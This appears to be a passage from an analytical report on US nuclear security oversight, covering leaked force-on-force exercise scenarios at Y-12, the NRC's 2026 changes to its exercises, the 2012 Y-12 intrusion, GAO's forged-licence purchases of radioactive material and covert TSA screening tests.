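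When GAO criticised the NRC's exercises in 2003, the NRC replied that GAO had mischaracterised its inspections and overlooked large improvements at the plants. It quoted GAO's point that most of these improvements were to the plants' security rather than the NRC's oversight. Both agencies could be right, since a plant may be well defended even if the exercise is too weak to show it.

### The leaked scenarios at Y-12

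Knowing the attackers' plan helps guards more than knowing the date. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), Y-12 staged four mock attacks on June 26, 2003, to gather realistic data for its security plan. A live test there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them to check the results.

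The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks, but the guards won all four. If the simulations had given them a 10 percent chance in each of those two, they would have won both by luck one time in a hundred. The simulations might also have been wrong. The site manager suspected a leak and started an inquiry, then asked the Inspector General for help.

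The inspectors found that two guards due to take part had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. The inspectors also watched the simulations and concluded that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They heard, too, that the order of the remaining three attacks had spread among the guards after the first.

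The Inspector General concluded that nobody should rely on the results. If the site manager had accepted them, analysts might have made the simulated guards more capable to match the results, and the leak would then have distorted the security plan.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors from Oak Ridge, the Tennessee complex that includes Y-12. Several described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target and whether to expect a diversion, swapped in their best people, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Guards, by their account, had parked trucks where they would need cover, and some had removed the batteries from their laser equipment or smeared mud or Vaseline over the sensors so that hits on them did not register. In one exercise in late 2000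 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the building, the target and the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead.

Nobody could produce documents to support these accounts. Two Wackenhut employees named in them denied passing on secret information. They said training focused on the site's weakest points, as the tests did, so a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak. This could explain why guards rehearsed at the right building, but not why they knew the exact number of attackers. One of the two said he knew of tampering with the laser equipment years earlier, and that anyone caught doing it had faced corrective action.

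The Inspector General found the guards' testimony credible and noted that Wackenhut had helped plan the tests it took part in. The Inspector General asked DOE to reconsider that arrangement and add safeguards against leaks. The DOE agency responsible for the weapons plants agreed.

A similar problem occurred in 2012, when inspectors went to Y-12 after an intrusion to test the guards' knowledge and skills. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined the leak of that test. Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported that supervisors at the same contractor, by then called WSI Oak Ridge, claimed they had not noticed the "Test Key" label on a document. The Inspector General did not believe them, and the inspectors had to postpone and rewrite the test.

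Exercise details have leaked at nuclear power plants as well. GAO's 2006 testimony, *Nuclear Power*, reported that the NRC had improved its exercises. But in one of the three inspections GAO watched, a lapse in protecting the scenario might have helped the guards perform better. Three inspections are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Who manages the attackers?

The industry later replaced OSRE's untrained attackers with a professional team, which the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) hired Wackenhut to supply. According to a letter from POGO to the NRC's chairman, Wackenhut also guarded 30 of the 64 nuclear plants, so it would be testing its own guards at nearly half of them. Complaints from the public and members of Congress led the NRC Office of the Inspector General to open a special inquiry.

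In 2025 the industry being tested still managed both teams of mock attackers. This conflict of interest can matter even if the attackers don't cheat. A team might approach a door slightly more cautiously or rehearse a little less, and an observer would have trouble telling this from an honest misjudgement.

The NRC relies on three safeguards in the exercises it runs. Its inspectors and military advisers oversee the attacking team, which must be independent of the site. It provides laser equipment built and calibrated to a DOE standard. It writes the scenarios itself, with little help from the owner. None of these applies when the NRC observes an exercise that the owner runs.

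NRC staff considered relaxing the second safeguard by letting sites use their own laser equipment. They dropped the idea because they found the sites' equipment varied too much in safety and capability, and because the NEI preferred to keep using the NRC's.

### Pauses and simulated explosions

The industry and its critics agree that some exercise results are unrealistic, but they disagree about which side benefits. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) states that simulations and time-outs can distort how guards perform, and it singles out "unattended openings", narrow pathways that cross a security boundary, as hard to simulate fairly. Industry representatives agreed and said that tactics that used these openings had led to results nobody could interpret. Brian complained instead that some of the controllers who decide who "lives" and who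 "dies" were volunteers from the plant with no security experience.

A controller's timing error can favour either side. On the invented path from fence to vault, a saboteur needs 240 seconds to break into the vault, and he is 480 seconds from finishing when the alarm at the outer door sounds. He cannot really break in during an exercise, so a controller makes him wait instead. If the controller lets him through after 150 seconds, he finishes 390 seconds after the alarm, and guards who take 400 seconds to respond arrive too late, though they would have been in time in a real attack. If the controller holds him for 330 seconds, he needs 570 seconds to finish, so guards who take 500 seconds arrive in time when they would really have been 20 seconds late.

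Other differences more clearly help one side or the other. Guards know that an attack is coming, and the attackers know more about the site than most real attackers could learn without an insider.

Neither side has shown how often such differences decide the outcome. The NRC rated none of its 2025 exercises indeterminate, which suggests that its inspectors rarely find distortions they consider serious. Smaller distortions may still have affected some results.

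### Two wins in two exercises

Even a perfectly realistic exercise gives only one result. If guards win each exercise independently with probability p, they win two out of two with probability p², which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.22. Guards who win only about 22 percent of exercises would therefore win both about one time in 20, so two wins cannot rule out a success rate that low at 95 percent confidence.

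| Exercises, all won | Lowest success rate the wins cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 22 percent |
| 3 | 37 percent |
| 14 | 81 percent |
| 29 | 90 percent |

At the 2025 rate, 29 exercises would take more than 40 years.

The 22 percent is only a limit. Most sites that win twice are probably much better than that, because guards across the country lost only 6 percent of exercises in 2025. But a good national average can include a weak site. Suppose guards at 19 of 20 sites win 97 percent of exercises and guards at the other site win half. The average is still about 95 percent. The weak site has a 25 percent chance of winning two exercises in a row and a 50 percent chance of winning one, so cutting an inspection from two exercises to one doubles the chance that the site gets through without a loss.

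An exercise may reveal faults even when the guards win, which is a good reason to hold exercises. But this also makes the quality of the scenario more important, because an attack that is easy to defeat may be over before most of the guards have done anything.

### What NRC staff proposed in February 2026

In January 2026 the NRC cut the exercises it runs at each inspection from two to one. Under the new arrangement, inspectors also observe one exercise run by the owner in each three-year cycle. The commissioners had approved this change in 2024, before the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the NEI asked the NRC to stop running exercises at power plants altogether. In September it said that, as a fallback, it would support having the NRC set the main features of each scenario and the owner write the details.

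NRC staff answered in February 2026 with the *Recommendations* paper (SECY-26-0015), which proposed running two exercises in a single visit and no longer observing the owner's exercise. A single exercise might end quickly, test only one line of attack, or be spoiled by bad weather or an artificiality, and inspectors would then have to come back. Running two would also make better use of the laser equipment and mock attackers already on site. Some industry representatives called the proposal a step backwards and an increase in oversight, while others preferred having both exercises in one visit.

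The staff also proposed to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. Losing an exercise would no longer be a violation in itself, but the owner would still have to correct any faults. The staff argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Without them, an owner might be more willing to try a difficult attack that could expose a weakness. The staff acknowledged that people might see the change as making owners less accountable for correcting faults.

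Owners could also choose to write their own scenarios. The NRC would pick the target sets, the lines of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and the owner would turn these into a detailed plan for the NRC to approve. Two inspectors would need two days to approve such a plan, whereas four would need three days to write one. The staff compared this with emergency drills, for which owners already write the scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because those drills simulate accidents rather than opponents trying to win. The Y-12 inquiry is a closer precedent. In that case, the Inspector General doubted whether the people being tested should help to plan the test. But owners already receive the attackers' plans before the exercise, so the proposal would increase an existing risk of leaks.

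The staff planned two further changes that did not need a vote. One was a cap on scenario difficulty, adapted from DOE's Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix. The NEI would propose the scoring method and NRC staff would evaluate it. With invented scores of four points for a vehicle bomb, three for an insider's help and three for a diversion, a cap of eight would let the attackers use any two of these but not all three.

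A cap would make exercises at different sites easier to compare, and the staff said it would keep the attack within what a private guard force could reasonably defend against. But the design basis threat is already supposed to set that limit. A site that can beat attackers with any two of the three capabilities in the invented version might still lose to an attacker with all three, and no exercise under the cap would show it. The staff conceded that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full design basis threat.

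The other change was to stop live testing of tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as the use of unattended openings, and have inspectors assess them in other ways. This would avoid some meaningless results, but a real attacker could still use an opening. Inspectors could measure it and check the sensors around it, though they would learn less about how guards react when someone comes through.

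### The commissioners' decision in April

The NRC's commissioners accepted much of this, but not the two exercises. Their decision, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), is dated April 2.

| Arrangement | Exercises in each three-year cycle | Who writes the scenario | Effective or ineffective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from January 2026 | One run by the NRC, one run by the owner | NRC for its own exercise, owner for the other | Yes |
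| Staff proposal | Two run by the NRC | Owner if it wishes, with NRC approval | No |
| Decision, until the end of 2028 | One run by the NRC, one run by the owner | Owner may have a larger role in the NRC's exercise | No |
| Decision, after 2028 | One run by the owner | To be settled in the transition plan | To be settled in the transition plan |

After 2028, the NRC will watch a single exercise that the owner conducts. The commissioners told staff to prepare to move away from the NRC's laser equipment and mock attackers, even though staff had found that sites' own equipment varied too much. Until then, inspectors are to look for cheaper ways to observe the owner's exercise, such as sending fewer people and using more technology. The staff must describe their transition plan by June 2028.

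In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the changes, arguing that owners know their facilities better than the NRC does, so their involvement would make the scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target, and both sides would learn more if they stopped worrying about who had won. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, had told reporters in March that nuclear plants were among the country's best-protected industrial sites and probably not an attacker's first choice, according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*.

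Edwin Lyman called the planned exercises a "stage-managed event" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He later pointed out that the commissioners chose an option for the period after 2028 that NRC staff had not offered them. He estimated that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year, and took this as a reason to keep the tests strict.

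Lyman also recalled that the industry had proposed much the same thing before September 11, 2001, with owners running the exercises and the NRC observing. Orrik, the head of OSRE, dismissed the plan as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC was close to adopting it when the attacks made weaker security politically unpopular.

*US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* (Gardner) reports the NRC's reply that concerns about conflicts of interest are "significantly reduced" once an exercise is for training and nobody passes or fails. An owner with no violation to fear has less reason to rig the result, but still has a reason to prefer an easier attack, because a harder one may expose a fault that is expensive to fix. Groom's point about local knowledge has the same difficulty, since staff who know where the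 site is weakest can write the most realistic attack or one that avoids that weakness.

### Does the decision comply with section 170D?

Congress made the exercises a legal requirement in 2005 by adding section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act (Title 42 of the U.S. Code). At least once every three years, the NRC must evaluate security at the facilities it selects. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate".

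Lyman reads this as requiring the NRC to run the exercises, and calls the decision "legally dubious". The section does require the NRC to conduct evaluations that include exercises, but it does not specify who must run the exercises. The NRC could argue that inspectors who watch and judge an owner's exercise are conducting an evaluation.

Lyman's argument about conflicts of interest has more factual support, because the NRC's own staff listed three safeguards and acknowledged that none applies when owners run the exercise. A legal challenge on this point would still be difficult, because the law leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the NRC. The NRC's position would be stronger if it explained what will replace the three safeguards. The April decision does not mention conflicts of interest, but the transition plan could still address them.

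For two decades, the NRC has run exercises with no cap on difficulty, which suggests that exercises harder than the cap allows are practicable. Its staff would answer that some of those exercises were unrealistic. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the February paper, but it did not propose ending NRC-run exercises.

The section also requires a yearly report to Congress on the results of each evaluation. Staff acknowledged that they would have to change the report's format because they would no longer formally decide outcomes. They could still describe faults and repairs, but Congress might no longer get a yearly count of the exercises that defenders lost, which is one of the few measures of the programme that the public can follow.

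By September 2026 the NRC had also proposed looser security rules and, according to Lyman, abolished the office it created after 2001 to oversee security. The April decision still stood. Under it, staff are to adjust oversight promptly if they see a significant decline in performance, but a decline would be hard to see. If 18 sites each held one exercise a year and the chance of losing an exercise doubled from 6 to 12 percent, guards would still lose two or fewer in about 63 percent of years, compared with 91 percent before the decline. A year with two losses would therefore look ordinary, and without outcome labels the number of losses might not be recorded.

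## What have real intrusions and covert tests found?

An announced exercise measures how guards perform after weeks of warning. Evidence of how they perform on an ordinary night has to come from unannounced intrusions, either by real intruders or by investigators posing as them. In July 2012, three peace activists broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee.

### Three activists at the uranium store

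Y-12 processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear arsenal, and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Before dawn on July 28, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and the Army veterans Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed cut their way towards the building that holds Y-12's highly enriched uranium. According to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in their appeal, *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015), they got through four layers of fences and several zones where guards could use lethal force.

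The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) gives the fullest account of the guards' response. Three of the fences surrounded the storage building. Guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off there, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

A guard inside the building, next to the point of entry, tried to check the alarms with a camera that could swivel and zoom. By then two of the activists had climbed through a hole in the first of the three fences and were cutting the second. The camera showed them, but the guard did not notice. Another guard silenced a local alarm without looking through the gun port or the viewing glass.

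Once they reached the building, the activists spray-painted slogans, hung banners, splashed blood and struck a corner of the wall with small hammers. Guards mistook the hammering for maintenance work.

The first officer to respond got his orders by mobile phone, although site rules made encrypted radio the main channel. He drove to the building and stayed in his vehicle briefly to take a call from a supervisor. He later told investigators he hadn't noticed the activists until they walked up to surrender. He got out without drawing his weapon and let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. They offered him bread and read him a statement about disarmament.

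A supervisor then arrived and told the officer to cover him while he put on protective gear, but the officer kept looking away toward other parts of the site. The supervisor secured the scene, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area. Tactical teams and armoured vehicles went out, and guards searched for other intruders.

### Broken cameras and divided contracts

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. A feature of another security device had also failed, and nobody could say when. The Inspector General thought that feature would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone if it had been working. Staff had tested such devices only by checking that they sent a signal, which did not show whether all their features worked.

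DOE required sites to begin repairing critical equipment within 24 hours. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" instead of "critical", so their repairs could wait longer. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said the limit there was 5 to 10 days, then conceded that this was a goal and not a requirement. At least one similar plant, Pantex in Texas, rated its cameras critical.

While equipment was broken, the site relied on compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to check each alarm. Federal officials at the site told the investigators that they could not make the contractor repair equipment while such measures were in place. They blamed a new oversight system under which contractors largely assessed themselves. One official added that some equipment might never be repaired because of the cost, so the compensatory measures for it would become permanent.

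Guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. They also said that maintenance workers regularly turned up after dark without warning, which would explain why they ignored the hammering. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons plants, questioned this. Site managers confirmed that some crews worked early in the morning, but said the guard company helped approve the work. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

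One company ran the fences, sensors and cameras, and another supplied the guards, each under its own contract with NNSA. During an $85 million security upgrade, the guard company raised many concerns about the new equipment. A joint working group judged a number of them significant, but the project manager deferred many of these, treating them as later enhancements. The maintenance crews also had to install the new equipment without extra staff, so the repair backlog grew.

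Budget decisions had weakened the defences as well. Before the storage building was finished in 2008, NNSA dropped a planned barrier that would have slowed intruders. Some officials said the building was strong enough without it, while others cited cost. After NNSA told the site in December 2011 to plan for less security funding, the guard company ended its nightly interior patrols and ran fewer roving patrols.

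### What the site's overseers had believed

Since at least 2010, official reports had described Y-12's security systems as working as intended. The local federal office based its favourable quarterly reports to NNSA on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA based its own high ratings on those reports. The layers of approval therefore depended largely on information from the contractors under review. Senior officials considered Y-12 one of the best-performing sites in the weapons complex.

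A separate DOE assessment in May 2012 had found a high probability that the site would detect intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. The alarms did go off during the intrusion, which is consistent with the assessment. But under Sandia's definition, detection also requires someone to judge that an alarm is real, and nobody did so until the activists had reached the building.

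### Which failures could a model have included?

A path model can represent several of these faults. An analyst could have entered a lower chance of assessment for the broken camera, less delay for the missing barrier and a longer response time for the reduced patrols.

The model could also have included the compensatory measure, and the time that measure adds may be easy to overlook. On the invented path from fence to vault, a 400-second response gives a P_I of 0.90. Suppose that response time depends on a working camera, and that when the camera is broken an officer must spend another 120 seconds going to look. The response then takes 520 seconds, but the saboteur needs only 510 seconds to finish once he reaches the fence. P_I falls to zero, even though an officer still checks every alarm.

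However, the analyst can use these inputs only for known faults. Federal and contractor officials at Y-12 received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody assessed the outages' combined effect on any one building. The monitoring software that Sandia explored in 2004 could have used such a list, but it would not have accounted for the broken feature that nobody had noticed.

The guards' behaviour is harder to model. A senior NNSA official thought that false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures might have made them complacent. An analyst can lower the modelled probability that an operator believes an alarm, but would need evidence of how often operators at that site dismiss real alarms. Several guards also explained away different signs of the same intrusion, so multiplying their chances of error as if the errors were independent would have made the defences look better than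 they were.

The calculation has no term for a divided contract or a rule that discourages federal staff from intervening. These arrangements affect P_I only through their results, such as late repairs. A model can estimate the effect of a camera that stays broken for six months, but it can't predict that two companies and their federal overseers will leave it broken.

The activists were unarmed and stayed outside the building, so the intrusion gives no estimate of P_N and does not show that a thief could have reached the uranium. The published inquiry also gives no clock times, so outsiders cannot calculate how late the guards were.

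### Repairs, a leaked test and an appeal

Within a day, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical and began repairs. One of the repaired cameras failed again within days. The site took steps to reduce false alarms and began adding fortifications around the building. NNSA moved the guard contract under the plant's operator and told the operator to explain why it should not lose its own contract. The guard company cancelled a plan to cut 70 jobs. NNSA accepted all eight of the Inspector General's recommendations, including regular in-depth reviews of contractors' performance.

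During the first attempt to check these improvements, the guards' knowledge test leaked, and an inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle the day before the test. According to the Associated Press report *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the questions had circulated widely among the guards, and similar leaks at other DOE sites might have gone unnoticed. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* attributed part of the problem to the email that sent the test to Y-12 for comment without detailed instructions for protecting it.

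The activists caused about $8,000 of damage, and the government shut the plant for 15 days to investigate its own failures. Prosecutors first charged the three with damaging government property and trespass, a misdemeanour. When they refused to plead guilty, the government replaced the trespass charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them on both counts. The judge sentenced Rice to 35 months and the two men to 62 months each.

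In May 2015 the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The Act requires an intent to interfere with the national defence, which the majority took to mean the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself against attack. The government had not argued that the shutdown affected the nuclear arsenal. The court left the convictions for property damage in place and ordered new sentences. Its ruling concerned what the activists intended and could foresee, so it isn't evidence of how serious the security failure was.

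### Forged licences for radioactive material

Government investigators sometimes test defences without warning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly tested whether someone using a fictitious company could obtain material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. Hospitals and industry use such material widely, and buyers need a licence from the NRC or from one of the 39 states that regulate it under an agreement with the NRC.

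GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the latest of these tests and summarises the earlier ones. In 2006, investigators also used a fraudulent licence to bring radioactive material through US border crossings.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Obtained a valid licence for one fictitious company and altered it | Sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Set up three fictitious companies, obtained a valid licence for one and altered it | Sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity |
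| 2022 | Forged a licence for fictitious companies | Two sellers shipped the material |

The 2022 test went further than the other two because the investigators paid for the material and had it shipped. They inspected each delivery to confirm it was what they had ordered, then refused it, so the material never left the control of the seller or the shipper.

International guidance ranks quantities of radioactive material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. For categories 1 and 2, the NRC required sellers to verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online system. GAO chose category 3, which can still cause permanent injury, because sellers could accept a copy of the licence. GAO also warned that someone could build up a category 2 quantity by buying from several sellers.

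GAO had planned to import some material to test customs officers, and asked companies on four continents for offers. One foreign seller went beyond what the rules required and checked the forged licence with a state regulator, which recognised the fraud and called the FBI. The FBI contacted GAO, and the investigators dropped the purchase. They eventually abandoned the whole import test, partly because some sellers would not use the shipper that GAO had vetted to return the material safely.

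The NRC partly agreed with GAO's advice to immediately require checks on category 3 licences. It was already drafting a rule to require them, which it expected to finish no earlier than the end of 2023, and it saw no sufficient basis for an emergency order in the meantime. They disagreed mainly about which consequences to count. The NRC counted prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much more than a category 3 quantity. GAO also counted deaths during evacuations, which it thought could number in the hundreds, and economic damage. It cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity of caesium and cost $156 million.

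The test showed that P_E in the risk equation was low for this kind of purchase, but the two agencies disagreed about C. Another successful purchase would not have resolved that disagreement.

The NRC did not issue the rule on schedule. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the NRC's commissioners voted against proceeding with the draft, and that the NRC confirmed in June 2024 that nearly all of this work had stopped. Eleven of the 18 recommendations on dirty bombs that GAO had made to the NRC since 2012 were still open. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to track category 3 material and strengthen the licence checks. The NRC made a further proposal on radioactive material in 2026.

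### Mock weapons at airport checkpoints

The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs covert tests of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. At Y-12, too, the sensor worked but the person who checked the alarm did not find the cause.

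The official results are secret, so the figure comes from officials who spoke to reporters. WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) carried a CNN report that government officials had confirmed the figure. Reporters wrote of dozens of airports, but John Roth, then the Inspector General, told a Senate committee that there had been eight.

*Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015) gives the best public description of the test design. Auditors without special knowledge or training tested the checkpoint as a whole under normal conditions, at airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. The results were consistent across all eight airports, and the failures involved equipment, procedures and human error. The results are more worrying because the testers did not need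 expertise to get through.

Within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson summoned TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the faults. The department reassigned TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway, according to Fortune (2015). TSA later opened a training academy and changed its procedures.

In 2017 the Inspector General tested the checkpoints again. A source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80 percent, according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. This looks like an improvement on 2015, but the public does not know how many tests there were or whether the testers hid the same items in the same ways.

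Repeated tests can be more useful when they cover the same system. In 2014, Roth's office tested checked baggage screening and found no improvement since its 2009 report, although TSA had spent more than $550 million on the screening in between.

### The dispute over shoes

The latest known round of covert tests led to a dispute about who could see the results. In July 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the rule requiring passengers to take off their shoes for screening. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) reports that covert tests afterwards found that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively. Joseph Cuffari, Roth's successor, sent Noem an urgent warning and issued his final report on November 1.

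The department classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that none of them were in TSA's leadership, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not discuss it with the auditors. Noem testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 Cuffari wrote to TSA that he had received no evidence of this and that the formal response, due within 90 days, was overdue.

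A DHS spokesperson replied that the department was confident in its many layers of security and that TSA had run more than 1,000 covert tests of its own in the past year, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. The number of tests is of little use for judging security unless the department also reveals how many the screeners passed.

In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA withdraw the policy. By then Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem, and in November he told a House hearing that the policy had never put anyone at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). Outsiders cannot judge who is right without the classified results. But even if the policy is safe, withholding a test result from the people who run the checkpoints defeats much of the purpose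 of testing them.

### What surprise adds

A covert test can catch habits and faults that staff would correct before an announced one. If Y-12 had expected mock attackers that week, managers might have repaired the stationary camera or told guards not to rely on it. The guards would also have been less likely to mistake hammering for maintenance. Similarly, a seller who expected GAO's test order would have called the regulator.

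Surprise is hardest to preserve when a test needs many people to cooperate. The auditors at the airports could join the queue, whereas a mock attack takes weeks of joint planning. Staff who have been through several covert tests may also learn what testers look like or tend to carry, and could then do better in tests without getting better at stopping real attackers.

### What small, chosen samples cannot show

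GAO bought material from two US sellers. The test was meant to show that the gap existed, and one purchase was enough to prove it. Two purchases are much weaker evidence of how common careless sellers are, just as two wins in exercises are weak evidence of how good a guard force is. GAO also looked for sellers that could supply what it wanted, so its sample was not random.

The 70 airport tests are a larger sample. If they were independent and random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 88 to 99 percent. But the testers chose the airports, the items and the hiding places. If screeners caught 90 percent of weapons in bags and 5 percent of those under clothing, testers who hid weapons only under clothing would report a failure rate of 95 percent, while testers who split their attempts equally between the two would report about 52 percent.

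The 95 percent figure is the better guide to what a well-informed attacker could do, just as the weakest path through a site is. To track progress, testers need to keep the mix of methods constant or publish separate results for each one.

A high failure rate in covert tests also does not measure deterrence. A checkpoint that misses most hidden weapons may still deter some attackers, because they cannot be sure of getting through and face prison if they fail. An undercover auditor faces no such risk and may try things that a real attacker would not.

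### Why armed sites rarely use covert attackers

Airport screeners do not carry guns, and a tester they catch can explain who he is. Armed guards might shoot a tester, and the risk is greatest where they are alert and quick to act. Warning the guards removes the danger but also most of the surprise. Warning only a few supervisors preserves more of it, but they might not be able to stop a guard who fires within seconds.

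GAO's precautions suggest another approach, which is to design the test so that nothing dangerous can happen even if the defences fail. A nuclear site could test parts of its system this way. With a supervisor who knows about the test, technicians could trigger a fence alarm with nobody near the fence, then record whether the operator checks it and how long an officer takes to respond. The area would have to be empty because guards might still rush there with loaded weapons.

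A small number of such tests can reveal a bad habit. If operators dismiss one real alarm in four, 12 covert alarms have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one dismissal, assuming the mistakes are independent. A site could also review how its staff handled past nuisance alarms, at no risk to anyone. At Y-12, such a review might have shown that guards were assessing alarms with cameras that the rules did not allow for that purpose. It would not have shown how the first officer to meet an intruder would behave. A site can test that safely only with simulated weapons and guards who know they are in an exercise.

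## Should regulators prescribe measures or test performance?

Two kinds of rule could address a failure like the broken camera at Y-12. A prescriptive rule would require a specific measure, such as starting to repair any broken camera within 24 hours. A performance-based rule would require a result, such as guards always being able to see what set off an alarm, and let the site choose how to achieve it.

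Most purposes allow either kind. The prescriptive examples below come from current US rules.

| Purpose | Prescriptive rule | Performance-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| See intruders at night | Light outdoor areas to 0.2 foot-candle, about 2 lux | Be able to detect and assess intruders at all times |
| Defeat attackers | Have at least ten armed responders | Have enough responders to defeat the design basis threat |
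| Train guards | Give 40 hours of on-the-job training | Make sure each guard can do the job |
| Stop thieves driving off with radioactive material | Disable the vehicle by some means other than removing the key | Disable the vehicle by any means that works |

### What each kind of rule does well

An inspector with a light meter can check the lighting rule in minutes, and a second inspector will get the same result. An inspector can also count armed responders on a random night without a path model, mock attackers or knowledge of the secret parts of the threat description. A prescriptive rule also applies on days when nobody is testing, and an owner cannot avoid it by using an optimistic calculation.

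But a site can obey every such rule and still be easy to attack. Suppose a regulator requires door sensors that catch 80 percent of intruders and vault sensors that catch 90 percent. The invented site with the roof hatch would comply, yet its P_I would be only 0.65, because the rule does not cover hatches. A performance-based rule requiring a P_I of at least 0.85 on every path would force the owner to find and fix the hatch. A rule that sets a fixed number of guards has the same weakness. In the simple gunfight model used earlier, four guards beat three attackers 74 percent of the time, but five attackers only 28 percent.

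Prescriptive rules can also go out of date. The rule against relying on key removal to secure a vehicle made sense when a thief could start one without the key. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed dropping the rule because most modern vehicles will not start without an electronically coded key.

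Performance-based rules suit unusual designs better. If a small reactor sits underground and cools itself without pumps, a ten-responder minimum may make its owner pay for guards who add little protection. The minimum also gives designers less reason to build security into the plant.

Regulating by performance is difficult because someone has to establish the result. On the path from fence to vault, P_I was 0.81, 0.77 or 0.69, depending on how the analyst treated uncertainty in the attacker's speed. An owner who needed 0.75 could choose a method that gave a pass, and an inspector would need considerable expertise to object. Inspectors therefore need both the owner's calculations and tests that the owner does not control.

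### Mixed systems

Most regulators both prescribe measures and set performance requirements, and IAEA guidance allows either approach or a combination. A state might, for example, require performance analysis for material that could be used in a weapon and prescribe a fixed list of measures for less dangerous material. This limits the expensive analysis to the material where a mistake would do the most harm.

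Britain relies more on outcomes. Since 2017, its Office for Nuclear Regulation has judged sites' security plans against its Security Assessment Principles. These describe what protection should achieve, and each site has to justify its own way of achieving it. This gives the site more freedom, but inspectors have to assess the site's justification instead of checking its measures against a list.

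US reactor rules combine a performance goal, defeating the design basis threat, with many fixed requirements. The 1979 rule for weapon-usable material had a similar mix. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing many of the fixed requirements for reactors.

### The June 2026 proposal

The main changes for power reactors are:

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
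| Armed responders | At least ten | A number the owner works out and records |
| Lighting | A fixed level | Lighting, low-light cameras or equivalent technology |
| Isolation zones, the clear strips beside barriers | Required | Optional, described in guidance |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full force-on-force exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
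| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals that reflect importance to safety |

Owners would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year, but a guard who stayed for six years might take part in two instead of six. The NRC would also stop requiring written exams and 40 hours of on-the-job training. It would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout, because its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice.

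Many fixed requirements would remain. A plant would still need two continuously staffed alarm stations and backup power for its perimeter sensors. Vital equipment would still normally have to be behind at least two barriers. The control room would have to be bullet-resistant, although an owner could use technology instead without asking the NRC first.

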